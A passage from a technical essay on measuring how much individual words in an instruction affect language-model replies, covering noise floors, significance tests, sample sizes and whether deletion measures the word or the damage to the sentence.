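| 80% | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 70% | 38% | 37% | 1% |
| 100% | 20% | 16% | 4% |
| 20% | 68% | 32% | 36% |

In the third row, deleting the word makes the model answer A every time. The deletion clearly has an effect, but the raw flip rate is lower than it would be if the instruction were unchanged. The raw flip rate can therefore be low even when a word matters, and noise alone can make it high.

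### The noise floor of an absolute difference

The same problem affects reply length and other text scores if the tester discards the sign of each difference. Suppose the length of a reply follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The difference between two independent replies then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the floor is

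$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{2}\, s = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\, s$$

If reply length has a standard deviation of 40 words, the average absolute difference in length is about 45 for an instruction word with no effect and about 46 for one that makes replies 10 words longer on average. The absolute difference barely changes with the effect, while the average signed difference would approach 10 as the number of replies grew.

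When the tester takes the absolute value of every difference before averaging, as Hackmann and colleagues do, collecting more replies brings the estimate closer to 45 words but doesn't lower this floor. Averaging the reply lengths for each version first, and then taking one absolute difference, does lower it. With 25 replies to each version, the floor drops by a factor of five, to 9 words.

### Does wording matter more on hard tasks?

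A word's ZIP score is the average flip rate over several changes to that word. Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that ZIP scores were higher on datasets where the model was less accurate, and they concluded that instructions have a greater effect on harder tasks. The table gives their results for "Let's think step-by-step" on GPT-4o mini. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The last column is an estimate of the noise floor, which is explained below.

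| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Top-scoring word | ZIP score | Estimated floor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT | 68.26 | step-by-step | 28.44 | 21.7 |
| GSM8K | 91.59 | step-by-step | 5.83 | 7.7 |
| Big Bench task | 96.93 | think | 3.80 | 3.0 |

The correlation between accuracy and score is −0.995, but it comes from only three datasets. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time. The p-value here, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if accuracy and score were unrelated, is 0.064. The researchers report similar correlations for four other instructions, three of them with p-values below 0.05. But all five correlations use the same model and the same three datasets, so they aren't independent.

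The scores could also be higher on AQUA-RAT because the model's answers to hard questions are less stable, whatever the wording. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a way to estimate how unstable they are. If a model's average accuracy is *p*, its accuracy on individual questions tends to follow a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution. This is a U-shaped curve in which the model gets most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Let *θ* be the accuracy on one question. Two runs differ in correctness with probability 2*θ*(1 − *θ*), and averaging this over the distribution gives

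$$2\, \mathrm{E}[\theta(1-\theta)] = p(1-p)$$

For an accuracy of 68.26%, the result is 0.6826 × 0.3174, or 21.7%. The three estimated floors correlate with accuracy at −0.998, so re-running an unchanged instruction could produce a correlation as strong as the published one.

These estimates are rough. They don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which ZIP does count, so the true floor on AQUA-RAT could be higher. They could also be too high, because Gohari Sadr and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, and Wang found less variation between runs at 0.2 than at 0.8 on one programming benchmark. The GSM8K estimate is probably too high, since it exceeds the actual score.

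The individual word scores on AQUA-RAT also fit the noise explanation. In an instruction to make a plan and then carry it out, "plan" scored 28.50, "step-by-step" 28.40 and "solve" 27.72. In another, "answer" scored 27.66 and "sure" 27.61. If noise gave every word the same high floor, it would produce near-ties like these. The words could also be about equally important, but that would be surprising for "answer" and "sure".

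There is also a good argument for the researchers' reading. A change in wording can shift a model's probabilities more when they are split between two answers than when one answer is nearly certain. If the change adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the correct answer, its probability rises from 50% to 62%, but only from 97% to 98.2%. The same change in log-odds would then have a larger effect on hard questions, in addition to any difference in noise.

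A tester could separate the two explanations by running the unchanged instruction twice on each dataset and measuring how often the answers differ. If they differ 27% of the time on AQUA-RAT, most of the score of 28.44 is noise, and the link with accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of wording. A rate of 10% would leave the original conclusion largely intact. Gohari Sadr and colleagues already re-ran the original instructions for their significance test, so those replies could be used to measure the rate.

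### Running the original instruction as a control

A tester who has collected several replies to each question under the full instruction can estimate that instruction's floor without any new calls. Five replies to a question form ten pairs. If the answers are A, A, A, A and B, four of the ten pairs disagree, which gives an estimate of 40%. Averaging over 150 questions is much more reliable than using one. The tester can estimate the floor for each altered instruction from its replies in the same way, and then compute the corrected flip rate for every word.

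Controlling for a model's ordinary variation can reverse a conclusion. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested in *Compared to What?* whether edits such as changing a patient's gender altered the medical advice of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They drew ten replies to each version of 100 cases and measured how far apart the two sets of answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1. On whether the patient could manage at home, the gender change produced almost the same distance for both models, 0.0201 and 0.0192. The distance was statistically significant only for the larger model, because its answers varied less when the prompt stayed the same.

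The edit's effect exceeded the noise floor in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. But in 12 of those 14, it did not differ significantly from the effect of a paraphrase. Exceeding the floor shows that the edit changed the replies, but not that the edit's meaning was responsible.

Cases where the model gave the same answer all 20 times contributed nothing to the test. For the larger model, answers varied in only 7 to 27 of the 100 cases, depending on the edit and the question. A set of questions that is easy for a model can therefore be much less informative than its size suggests.

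### ZIP's rank-sum test

Gohari Sadr and colleagues use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to decide which words are significantly important. For each word, they run the original instruction as many times as the word has variants, then score the outputs from these runs and from the variants by how much they disagree with the original output. The test ranks all the scores together and checks whether one set has higher ranks than chance would explain.

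For example, suppose four variants of a word score 28, 29, 30 and 31, and four re-runs of the original instruction score 24, 25, 26 and 27. There are 70 ways to divide eight ranks into two groups of four, and only two put the four highest ranks in the same group. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.05.

Unlike the ZIP score, the test accounts for the noise floor. But a word can pass even if it exceeds the floor only slightly. In the example, the averages are 29.5 and 25.5, and the score of 29.5 would make the word look far more influential than the 4-point difference does. Reporting that difference beside each score would solve the problem.

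A word's chance of passing also depends on how many variants it has. With three variants and three re-runs, the smallest possible p-value in an exact test is 2/20, or 0.1, so the word can't pass however large its effect is. ZIP averages about nine variants per word, but some words may have fewer after filtering. If nouns keep more of their substitutes than prepositions, they have a better chance of passing, which could partly explain why nouns were so common among the significant words.

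### Comparing whole distributions of replies

Open-ended replies have no final answer to compare, and almost any two of them differ in wording. Rauba and colleagues therefore compare the distribution of replies before and after replacing a word. They draw 40 replies to each version of the prompt at temperature 1 and convert each reply to an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. They then use the energy distance to measure how far apart the two sets of embeddings are.

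Let *X* and *X*′ be replies to the original prompt, *Y* and *Y*′ replies to the altered one, and *d* the distance between two embeddings. The energy distance is

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\, \mathrm{E}[d(X,Y)] - \mathrm{E}[d(X,X')] - \mathrm{E}[d(Y,Y')]$$

The first term measures how far apart the two sets are, and the other two subtract the variation within each set. (The formula in the paper uses a similarity function, which would reverse the sign, but the published code uses distances.) If we replace the embeddings with final answers and set the distance to 0 for matching answers and 1 for different ones, the energy distance is exactly twice the corrected flip rate derived above.

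The published code gives even a word with no effect a score above zero. When it averages the distances within a set of replies, it includes the distance from each reply to itself, which is always zero, so the variation within the set looks smaller than it is. With 40 replies in each set, a word with no effect scores about 5% of the average distance between two replies. This could account for part of the weak agreement between models that Rauba and colleagues found, since words scoring near this level would be ranked mostly at random. Scoring the same model twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from this randomness.

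A permutation test checks whether a score is larger than chance would produce. Rauba and colleagues pool the 80 replies, shuffle them, split them into two new sets of 40 and recompute the energy distance, repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original. The shuffled distances have the same built-in floor as the original, so the floor doesn't distort the p-value.

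In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words was significant. Rauba and colleagues take this to confirm that the model is stable, but the test may have been too strict. It averages the p-values of all the substitutes for a word. If three substitutes have p-values of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.37, which hides strong evidence that one of them changed the replies. If three substitutes had no effect and their p-values were independent, the average would fall below 0.05 only about 0.06% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Testing each substitute separately, with a correction for the number of tests, would avoid this excessive strictness.

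### Testing many words

At a significance threshold of 0.05, 5% of words that have no effect will still look significant. In ten independent tests of such words, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The five instructions that Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested on classification tasks have about 55 words in total. Testing every word on three datasets takes about 165 tests per model, and about eight would look significant by chance even if no word had an effect.

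The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For ten words, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.005. Yang and colleagues applied it to each group of 12 tests, which gave a threshold of about 0.004. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects at least as many real effects. It compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

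A stricter threshold requires more shuffles in a permutation test. The smallest p-value above zero that 500 shuffles can give is 0.002, which is low enough for ten words. For a system prompt of 1,000 words, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00005, so the tester would need at least 20,000 shuffles. The shuffles reuse the same replies, so they take only computing time.

### How many questions a test needs

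Suppose answers differ on 5% of questions when the tester re-runs the original instruction, and on 10% when the tester deletes a word. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at a threshold of 0.05. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ measured on separate sets of questions, the number of questions in each set is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[ p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) \right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.1375}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

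The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 150 questions in each set, the chance of detecting this difference is about 38%. With a Bonferroni correction for ten words, the required number of questions rises to about 730.

Pairing can reduce these numbers. The tester uses the same questions for the control and the deletion, and looks only at the questions on which the two comparisons disagree. Let *b* be the share of questions whose answer changes only after the deletion, and *c* the share whose answer changes only in the control. The formula becomes

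$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[ b + c - (b-c)^2 \right]}{(b-c)^2}$$

In the example, *b* − *c* is always 0.05, but the sum *b* + *c* depends on how far the changes fall on the same questions:

| Questions that change in both comparisons | *b* | *c* | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no relation) | 9.5% | 4.5% | about 430 |
| 4% | 6% | 1% | about 210 |
| 5% (every control change) | 5% | 0% | about 150 |

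Some overlap is likely, because a question the model answers inconsistently can change in either comparison. Wang gives a similar example comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The difference has to be about 11 percentage points to be significant when the models get separate sets of questions and give one reply to each, but only 2 to 4 points when they get the same questions and several replies to each are averaged. Results from two versions of an instruction on one model should be even more alike than results from two models, so pairing results by question may help more.

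Five replies to each of 86 questions carry less information than one reply to each of 430 questions, because replies to the same question tend to resemble one another. The same applies to ZIP's nine variants per word. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem by resampling whole questions, along with all their paraphrases, when it calculates uncertainty. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

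A paired test of a ten-word instruction needs twelve runs per question: one with the original instruction, one repeating it as a control, and ten with a different word deleted each time. With 430 questions and one reply per run, that is 5,160 calls, or about $107 at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices and reply lengths used earlier. A Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 730 questions, which would cost about $182, slightly more than the earlier test with 150 questions and five replies each.

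## Does deletion measure the word or the damage to the sentence?

Repeating the original instruction shows whether deleting a word changes the replies more than chance would, but not why they change. If the reply changes when "Explain your answer briefly" becomes "Explain your briefly", the cause could be the missing noun, the broken grammar or both. The leave-one-out score combines these effects in one number.

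Deleting a word can leave a sentence that is unlike the text in a model's training data, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. Critics of deletion argue that training does not prepare a model to handle such inputs sensibly, so its response may be arbitrary. The model may change its reply only because the sentence is broken, which makes an unimportant word seem important. It may also respond as if nothing were missing, which hides the importance of the deleted word.

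### Classifiers that kept their answers on nonsense

The best-known evidence of undetected damage is in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), by Feng, Wallace and colleagues. They measured a word's importance by its leave-one-out score, which is how much the probability of the predicted answer falls when the word is deleted. They then removed the least important word, recalculated the scores and repeated this while the network's answer stayed the same. If low scores identify words that the network doesn't depend on, the words left at the end should be the ones that matter.

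The researchers shortened the questions in SQuAD, where a network answers from a paragraph, and in VQA, where it answers from a picture. In SNLI, where a network decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, they shortened the second sentence. The shortened versions averaged 2.27 words in SQuAD, 2.30 in VQA and 1.50 in SNLI. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

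Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the networks had answered correctly. They showed one group of people the full texts and another group the shortened ones.

| Task | Human score, full text (%) | Human score, shortened text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 |
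| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 |

The networks gave the same answers to both versions. People did much worse on the shortened texts, except in the "neither" category of SNLI.

In one reduction, a paragraph described where two American football teams practised, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without "Broncos", nobody can tell which team the question is about. Yet "Broncos" had the lowest single-word score in the sentence, and removing it barely changed the network's confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the network rather than in the score, because the network did make little use of the word.

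The scores were also unstable. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although only one supposedly unimportant word had been deleted in between.

Feng and colleagues attribute these results partly to overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a network to make uncertain predictions on fragments. When they trained the networks further to make uncertain predictions on the shortened texts, SQuAD questions could be reduced only to an average of 4.97 words, and accuracy on full questions stayed about the same. The Tesla question was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?".

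These small, specialized networks predated chat models and could not reply that a question was unclear. The experiment shows that a network can miss severe damage to a sentence, but it does not show how often current models do.

### Why the response to a strange input can be arbitrary

An older objection, from Hooker and colleagues, is that performance could fall after part of the input is removed either because information is lost or because the altered input is unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject this version of the objection. They argue that, for a particular trained model, the prediction clearly changed because part of the input was replaced, and that a model trained on such altered inputs would be a different model.

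Their own objection is that readers expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but when an input is unlike anything in that data, the output depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers from which training started.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, a tester replaces it with a mask symbol that never appeared in the training data and measures how much the probability of the correct label drops. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network gives "good" a 95% probability of being positive and "bad" a 95% probability of being negative. If it gives the mask symbol a 70% probability of being positive, "good" scores 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 and "bad" scores 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. Another training run might give the symbol a 30% probability of being positive, which would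 swap the two scores even though the network had learned the same thing about both words.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including damaged inputs in training. For every training text, they added a copy that kept only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and made the networks much more robust to missing words. They also compared five ways of removing words, including deletion, a mask symbol and blocking the network's attention to a word. Some produced stranger inputs than others, but the choice of method mattered much less than the extra training. These networks, too, were classifiers and are now several generations old.

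The company Guide Labs applied the same idea from the start when it trained Steerling-8B, a recent language model, to restore masked tokens. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring the effect of removal is valid only if the model saw inputs with missing tokens during training, as Steerling-8B did. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

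Steerling-8B was trained to predict the words behind masks, so a mask probably represents an unknown word rather than a missing one. A score based on the mask may therefore be closer to an average over possible substitutes than to a deletion score. Someone testing a closed chat model can't retrain it, so they have to work with however it responds to a missing word.

### What a chat model does with a gap

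Unlike a classifier, a chat model can respond to a damaged instruction in many ways. The appendix to the ZIP paper by Gohari Sadr and colleagues lists replies from GPT-4o mini to very short instructions with words missing. These are some of them:

| Original instruction | What was missing | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Print the digits 123 | 123 | 1234567890 |
| Say the word green | green | Hello |
| Print the digits 123 | Print | One |
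| Repeat the term mirror | Repeat | Reflection |
| Say the word green | word | Green |
| Repeat the term mirror | the | Mirror |

"Print the digits" is a complete instruction but a different request, and the model answered it sensibly by printing all ten digits. "Say the word" is unfinished, and the reply "Hello" looks like a guess at the missing word. "The digits 123" contains no request, and the reply "One" fits no obvious reading of it. The last two instructions were also damaged, but the model replied as if they were intact.

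A model can also respond to a damaged instruction by asking what the user meant, or by refusing. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) warns that unnatural text can trigger refusals, in which case the test records a reaction to the edit itself. It also points out that a model may keep answering from general knowledge after the relevant words are gone. For example, models have continued to label the sentiment of texts after researchers removed every word expressing sentiment.

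A flip rate treats these cases as follows:

| Response to the gap | Counts as a change? | Likely reason for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the missing word correctly | No | The other words gave it away |
| Asks what the user meant | Yes | The gap |
| Refuses | Yes | The gap |
| Answers a different request | Yes | The missing meaning |

Suppose that deleting a word leaves 60 of 100 replies unchanged, while the model gives a different answer in 20, asks for clarification in 15 and refuses in 5. The flip rate is 40%, but half of the changes, the clarification requests and refusals, are reactions to the gap in the sentence. Reporting the three kinds of change separately requires no extra model calls, although someone has to sort the replies.

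Correct guesses are harder to detect because the reply looks the same as if the word were still there. Replacing the word with one that has a different meaning reveals them, because the model no longer has a gap to fill. If deleting a word doesn't change the answer but replacing it with its opposite does, the model probably inferred the missing word from the rest of the sentence.

Even a tiny edit can change a model's output for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can do this, and they recommend measuring this sensitivity to surface form separately. A tester could include a few such edits as an additional control and check whether deleting a word changes more replies than deleting a comma.

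### Shifted positions and added symbols

Deletion also changes the positions of later words, which a language model tracks. Deleting "deep" from "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" moves every later word, including those in the question that follows the instruction, at least one position earlier. Deleting the first word can also change how the next word is split into tokens, if the tester capitalizes it.

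*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes a way to avoid both problems by keeping the token in its place but excluding it from the attention calculation. Liaw and colleagues also use this method, which requires access to the model's internals.

An experiment with small models suggests that losing a word's position can matter. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 Small from scratch and tested how accurately they distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Deleting all function words, such as "the", "at" and "is", lowered accuracy more than keeping them in place but blocking attention to and from them. The researchers conclude that the positions of these words help the models process a sentence.

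That difference may partly arise because an empty place still shows that a function word stood there. The results of blocking attention also varied between training runs. The experiment removed every function word at once from sentences where such words are common. Deleting one word from an instruction shifts the later tokens far less, so the effect of that shift on a large model could be negligible.

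Replacing a word with a blank keeps its place in the sentence but adds a symbol with its own meaning. In forms and school exercises, an underscore marks a gap to fill in, so a chat model that receives "Let's think _" may try to complete the sentence. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that every way of masking has a weakness, and that grey patches in an image, for example, can give a model artificial information. They used a dedicated mask token inside each network, which someone testing a closed model can't do.

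In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found that mask symbols worked badly in GPT-2. Their test keeps only the words that a method rates most important, checks how well the model's original prediction survives, and repeats this with random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen words beat, so a useless method should score about 50%. On film reviews, one method had a win rate of 59.8% when the researchers deleted the other words, but only 12.9% or 13.4% when they replaced them with one of two mask symbols. The model and the chosen words were the same, so the symbols must have caused the drop. However, four-fifths of the text was masked, which made the input far more unusual than an instruction with one masked word.

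A blank can also change how a model splits the rest of the text into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) gives an example from DNA models, where N marks an unknown position. One model normally groups several letters into each token. Masking 20 to 50 positions broke up these groups and increased the number of tokens by a factor of 1.28 to 1.67. A second model uses one token per letter, so its token count stayed the same. The same test therefore measured lost evidence in the second model but a mixture of lost evidence and altered tokens in the first. If the tokenizer is public, someone who replaces words in an instruction with underscores can check for this by counting the tokens before and after.

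### Twenty instructions with a known key word

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested which method finds the right words by writing 20 prompts in which the key word is known. Each is an instruction to produce a particular word, number or letter, such as "Say the word green" or "Type the letter X". A method passes if it gives that key word the highest score. They compared ZIP, which mostly replaces words, with LIME, which deletes random selections of words.

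| Model | ZIP correct | LIME correct | ZIP ties counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 60% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 55% | 3 |
| Mixtral | 95% | 80% | 1 |
| Llama 2 | 90% | 55% | 1 |

(The published list of words for GPT-4o mini contains only one mistake, which would make ZIP's score 95%.)

The last column counts the instructions on which the key word shared the top score with another word. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, "word" scored as high as "pizza" in "Answer with the word pizza". Without the ties, ZIP's score on that model would be 85%, still well above LIME's. On Mixtral, the two methods differed on only three instructions, all in ZIP's favour. If the methods were equally good, three differences would all point the same way a quarter of the time.

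The larger problem is that a replacement method could hardly fail on this task. All 20 instructions ask the model to copy a word, so replacing that word almost guarantees a different output. For example, "Say the word blue" produces "Blue", which counts as a failure to say "green". Replacing another word usually leaves a clear request for the same output, as in "Say the term green".

Most instructions don't work this way. A model can follow "Let's think step-by-step" without repeating any of its words, and a good synonym for "step-by-step" may have the same effect. The test includes no key words with interchangeable synonyms, which are the important words a replacement score is most likely to miss.

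The test also assumes that only the key word should affect the output, but removing "Print" from "Print the digits 123" changed GPT-4o mini's output to "One". LIME ranked "Print" first for this instruction, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues counted that as an error. However, the verb specifies what to do with the digits. "Print" and "123" are both correct answers if the question is which deletions change the output.

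LIME's poor result also doesn't show that leave-one-out scores would do badly. LIME deletes several words at a time, and some of its test prompts were single words. The model replied "Numbers" to "digits" and "Reflect" to "mirror". Leave-one-out deletes only one word at a time, so it would always keep three words of a four-word instruction. The experiment didn't include the plain leave-one-out score, although it would have been the natural comparison.

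A fairer test would use instructions with a measurable effect that doesn't depend on copying. In "Answer in two sentences", the key word is "two", and its effect can be measured by counting sentences. Deleting it leaves "Answer in sentences", which is good English but sets no limit. Replacing it with "a couple of" keeps the limit, while replacing it with "five" changes it. Such a test would include words that each method could plausibly get wrong. The suffixes that Hackmann and colleagues used, such as "Give a detailed answer", come closer, but they didn't check which word in the suffix scored highest.

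### Why checking a score with the same edit is circular

Most instructions have no known key word, so researchers often check a ranking by removing the top-ranked words and measuring how much the output changes. As Sarpong and Commey's survey explains, this measure is called comprehensiveness, and its counterpart, sufficiency, measures how much of the prediction is lost when only the top-ranked words remain.

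Checking a ranking by deleting the top-ranked word is circular if deletion also produced the ranking. The word with the highest leave-one-out score is, by definition, the one whose deletion changes the output most, so deleting it again on the same questions can only confirm this. New questions would show whether the ranking is stable, but the deletion would damage the sentence in the same way. If "answer" in "Explain your answer briefly" scored high only because "Explain your briefly" is bad English, it would pass the check for the same reason. Removing several words together is a little more informative, because their joint effect doesn't follow from their separate scores.

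Other checks have the same flaw. Sarpong and Commey point out that some tests reward a method when its scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty input. Shapley values always do, so they pass automatically, even though they can't distinguish the two imaginary two-word models described earlier.

In 2026, Basu and Chakraborty tested faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches a model's actual behaviour, by comparing the chosen words with random sets of the same size. Removing any set damages the text, so only an effect beyond that of the random sets counts in favour of the chosen words. They also applied the test to ten recent models, scoring steps of written reasoning instead of words. Their results differed from those of an older benchmark, ERASER, in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of these only ERASER's result was positive. For one Llama model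 with 70 billion parameters, removing the supposedly important steps scored 0.95 on ERASER's scale, yet those steps beat only 19% of the random sets.

A ten-word instruction has only 45 pairs of words, so a tester can easily try deleting every pair instead of a random sample. A tester who believes that "think" and "step-by-step" matter most can then see where that pair ranks. Like random deletion, however, this doesn't control for grammar. Deleting some pairs leaves a grammatical sentence and deleting others doesn't, so a pair may rank high because its removal does unusual damage to the sentence.

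*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects a different bias. Some earlier metrics keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text. With a Llama model on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while a standard gradient method kept 18. The random scores beat the gradient method on sufficiency, by 0.132 to 0.089.

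Their solution is to raise every score *s*ᵢ to a power *α*, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share *π* of the *m* words:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, keep half the words on average. With *α* = 2, they become 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, and keep about 36%. After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models in the main experiment. The method removes words by setting their internal values to zero, and Huang and Chan concede that the result may still differ from natural text. The method also can't run on a closed model, but the principle of removing equal amounts before comparing two methods still applies.

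### In defence of deletion

Defenders of deletion can reply that chat models often receive broken sentences. People send search terms, half-finished questions and messages with missing words, and the web text used in training is full of them. A missing word is much less unusual for a chat model than an unfamiliar mask symbol was for the classifiers in Hase and colleagues' example. GPT-4o mini's correct reply to "Say the green" fits this view, though a few replies from one model are weak evidence.

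Replacing words instead of deleting them can also produce unnatural text. Basu and Chakraborty fill gaps with words from other texts, which in their example turns a phrase from a film review into "gorgeous a seductive an". Herrewijnen and colleagues add that text written by a language model may contain hidden patterns that the tested model responds to. If researchers retrain a model to accept damaged inputs, the scores describe the retrained model and not the one that people use.

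For a developer who is thinking of cutting a word, a leave-one-out score also accurately measures the effect of that edit, whatever the cause. It doesn't show that the model responds to the word's meaning, or that another instruction without the word would have the same effect. Similarly, the low score for "Broncos" accurately reflected that network's behaviour, even though the word was relevant to the question.

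### A comparison that would separate the two

Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with replacement on the same texts, using seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks. They treated the words with the highest attention weights as the important ones. In 5 of the 28 comparisons, switching from deletion to replacement moved the win rate across 55%, their threshold for positive evidence. The largest gap was on SNLI sentences with Llama 3.2, where the win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion, much better than random, to 42.6% with replacement, worse than random. With Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two edits gave nearly identical win rates of 77.3% and 77.5%.

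Most gaps on short texts were small, with a median of 1.7 points. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on these texts, but replacement gave the higher rate for most models on long film reviews. Because the direction of the bias varies, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. These tests removed 80% of each text and left the instruction unchanged, so they don't show how large the gap would be for one word of an instruction.

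An experiment on instructions would have to vary the loss of the word and the damage to the sentence separately. For "answer" in "Explain your answer briefly", the four combinations could be:

| | Sentence intact | Sentence damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Noun kept | Explain your answer briefly | Explain answer your briefly |
| Noun lost | Explain this briefly | Explain your briefly |

The tester would compare the replies to each of the other three versions with the replies to the original, then subtract the noise floor from each difference. If deletion changes 17% of the answers, "Explain this briefly" changes 15% and the scrambled version changes 2%, most of the deletion score comes from losing the noun. If "Explain this briefly" changes 2% and the scrambled version changes 15%, most of it comes from the damage to the sentence. Replacing the noun with a blank, as in "Explain your _ briefly",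 would show the effect of the added symbol, and replacing it with a synonym such as "response" would show whether the exact word matters.

The instructions should include some words whose deletion leaves the sentence grammatical, such as "deep" in "Take a deep breath", and some whose deletion breaks it, such as "breath". If damage to the sentence inflates deletion scores, those scores should exceed the scores from meaning-changing substitutes mainly in the second group. Gohari Sadr and colleagues collected replies to both deletions and substitutes for the same instructions, but their grammar filter was designed to discard the broken sentences that this comparison needs.

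For a first attempt, six altered versions of the instruction would be enough for each word: one with the word deleted, one with it blanked out, one with the sentence scrambled, and three with substitutes for the word. A ten-word instruction would then need 62 versions, including the original and a repeat of it as a control. Running each version once on 430 questions would take 26,660 calls, or about $555 at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices and reply lengths used earlier.

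## Does a score show what the model uses?

Suppose a tester shows that deleting a word changes a model's replies by more than the noise floor, and that damage to the sentence isn't the cause. Whether this means the model uses the word depends on the definition of "use".

### Three meanings of "use"

A model can be said to use a word if the reply would have been different without it, which is counterfactual dependence. "Use" can also mean internal use, where information from the word takes part in the computation that produces the reply. A third meaning is that the word is a good reason for the reply, as the "5" in a problem about Alice's 5 apples is for the answer.

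A word can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose a user asks a question in English and adds "Answer in English". Deleting "in English" doesn't change the language of the reply, so that language doesn't depend on the phrase. The phrase is still a good reason to reply in English, and the model may well have processed it.

Removal tests measure only counterfactual dependence. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who study the insides of neural networks often equate dependence with causation. The idea of counterfactual dependence goes back to David Hume, and the philosopher David Lewis made it precise in 1973. Lewis later noted that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation.

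In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Whether the bottle breaks therefore depends on neither rock, just as a reply may depend on neither of two redundant words. In a related case, called preemption, one cause keeps another from acting. Researchers have found components of a language model, called attention heads, that take over only when another head stops working. Switching off one head at a time reveals the active head but misses its backup.

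Also, when one event depends on a second and the second depends on a third, the first doesn't always depend on the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depended on the ducking and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

Part of a prompt can affect a model's reply without changing the final answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave three models a problem about the combined weight of two people, whose answer is 623 pounds. They then added a note with a wrong weight for one person, which would make the total 622. GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in 9 of 10 replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. In one of its other replies, Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out that the note conflicted with the problem and answered 623. The note prompted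 this objection, and the objection kept the answer correct, so comparing only final answers would suggest that the note had not affected that reply.

Mueller wrote mainly about components inside a network, so the argument applies to words only by analogy. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown a clear case like the two rocks in a large language model, where several causes usually each have a measurable effect. Mueller still considers counterfactual tests the most practical approach, but recommends switching components on as well as off. For words, this means adding them as well as deleting them, which can reveal more effects but still tests only dependence.

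### Low scores and default behaviour

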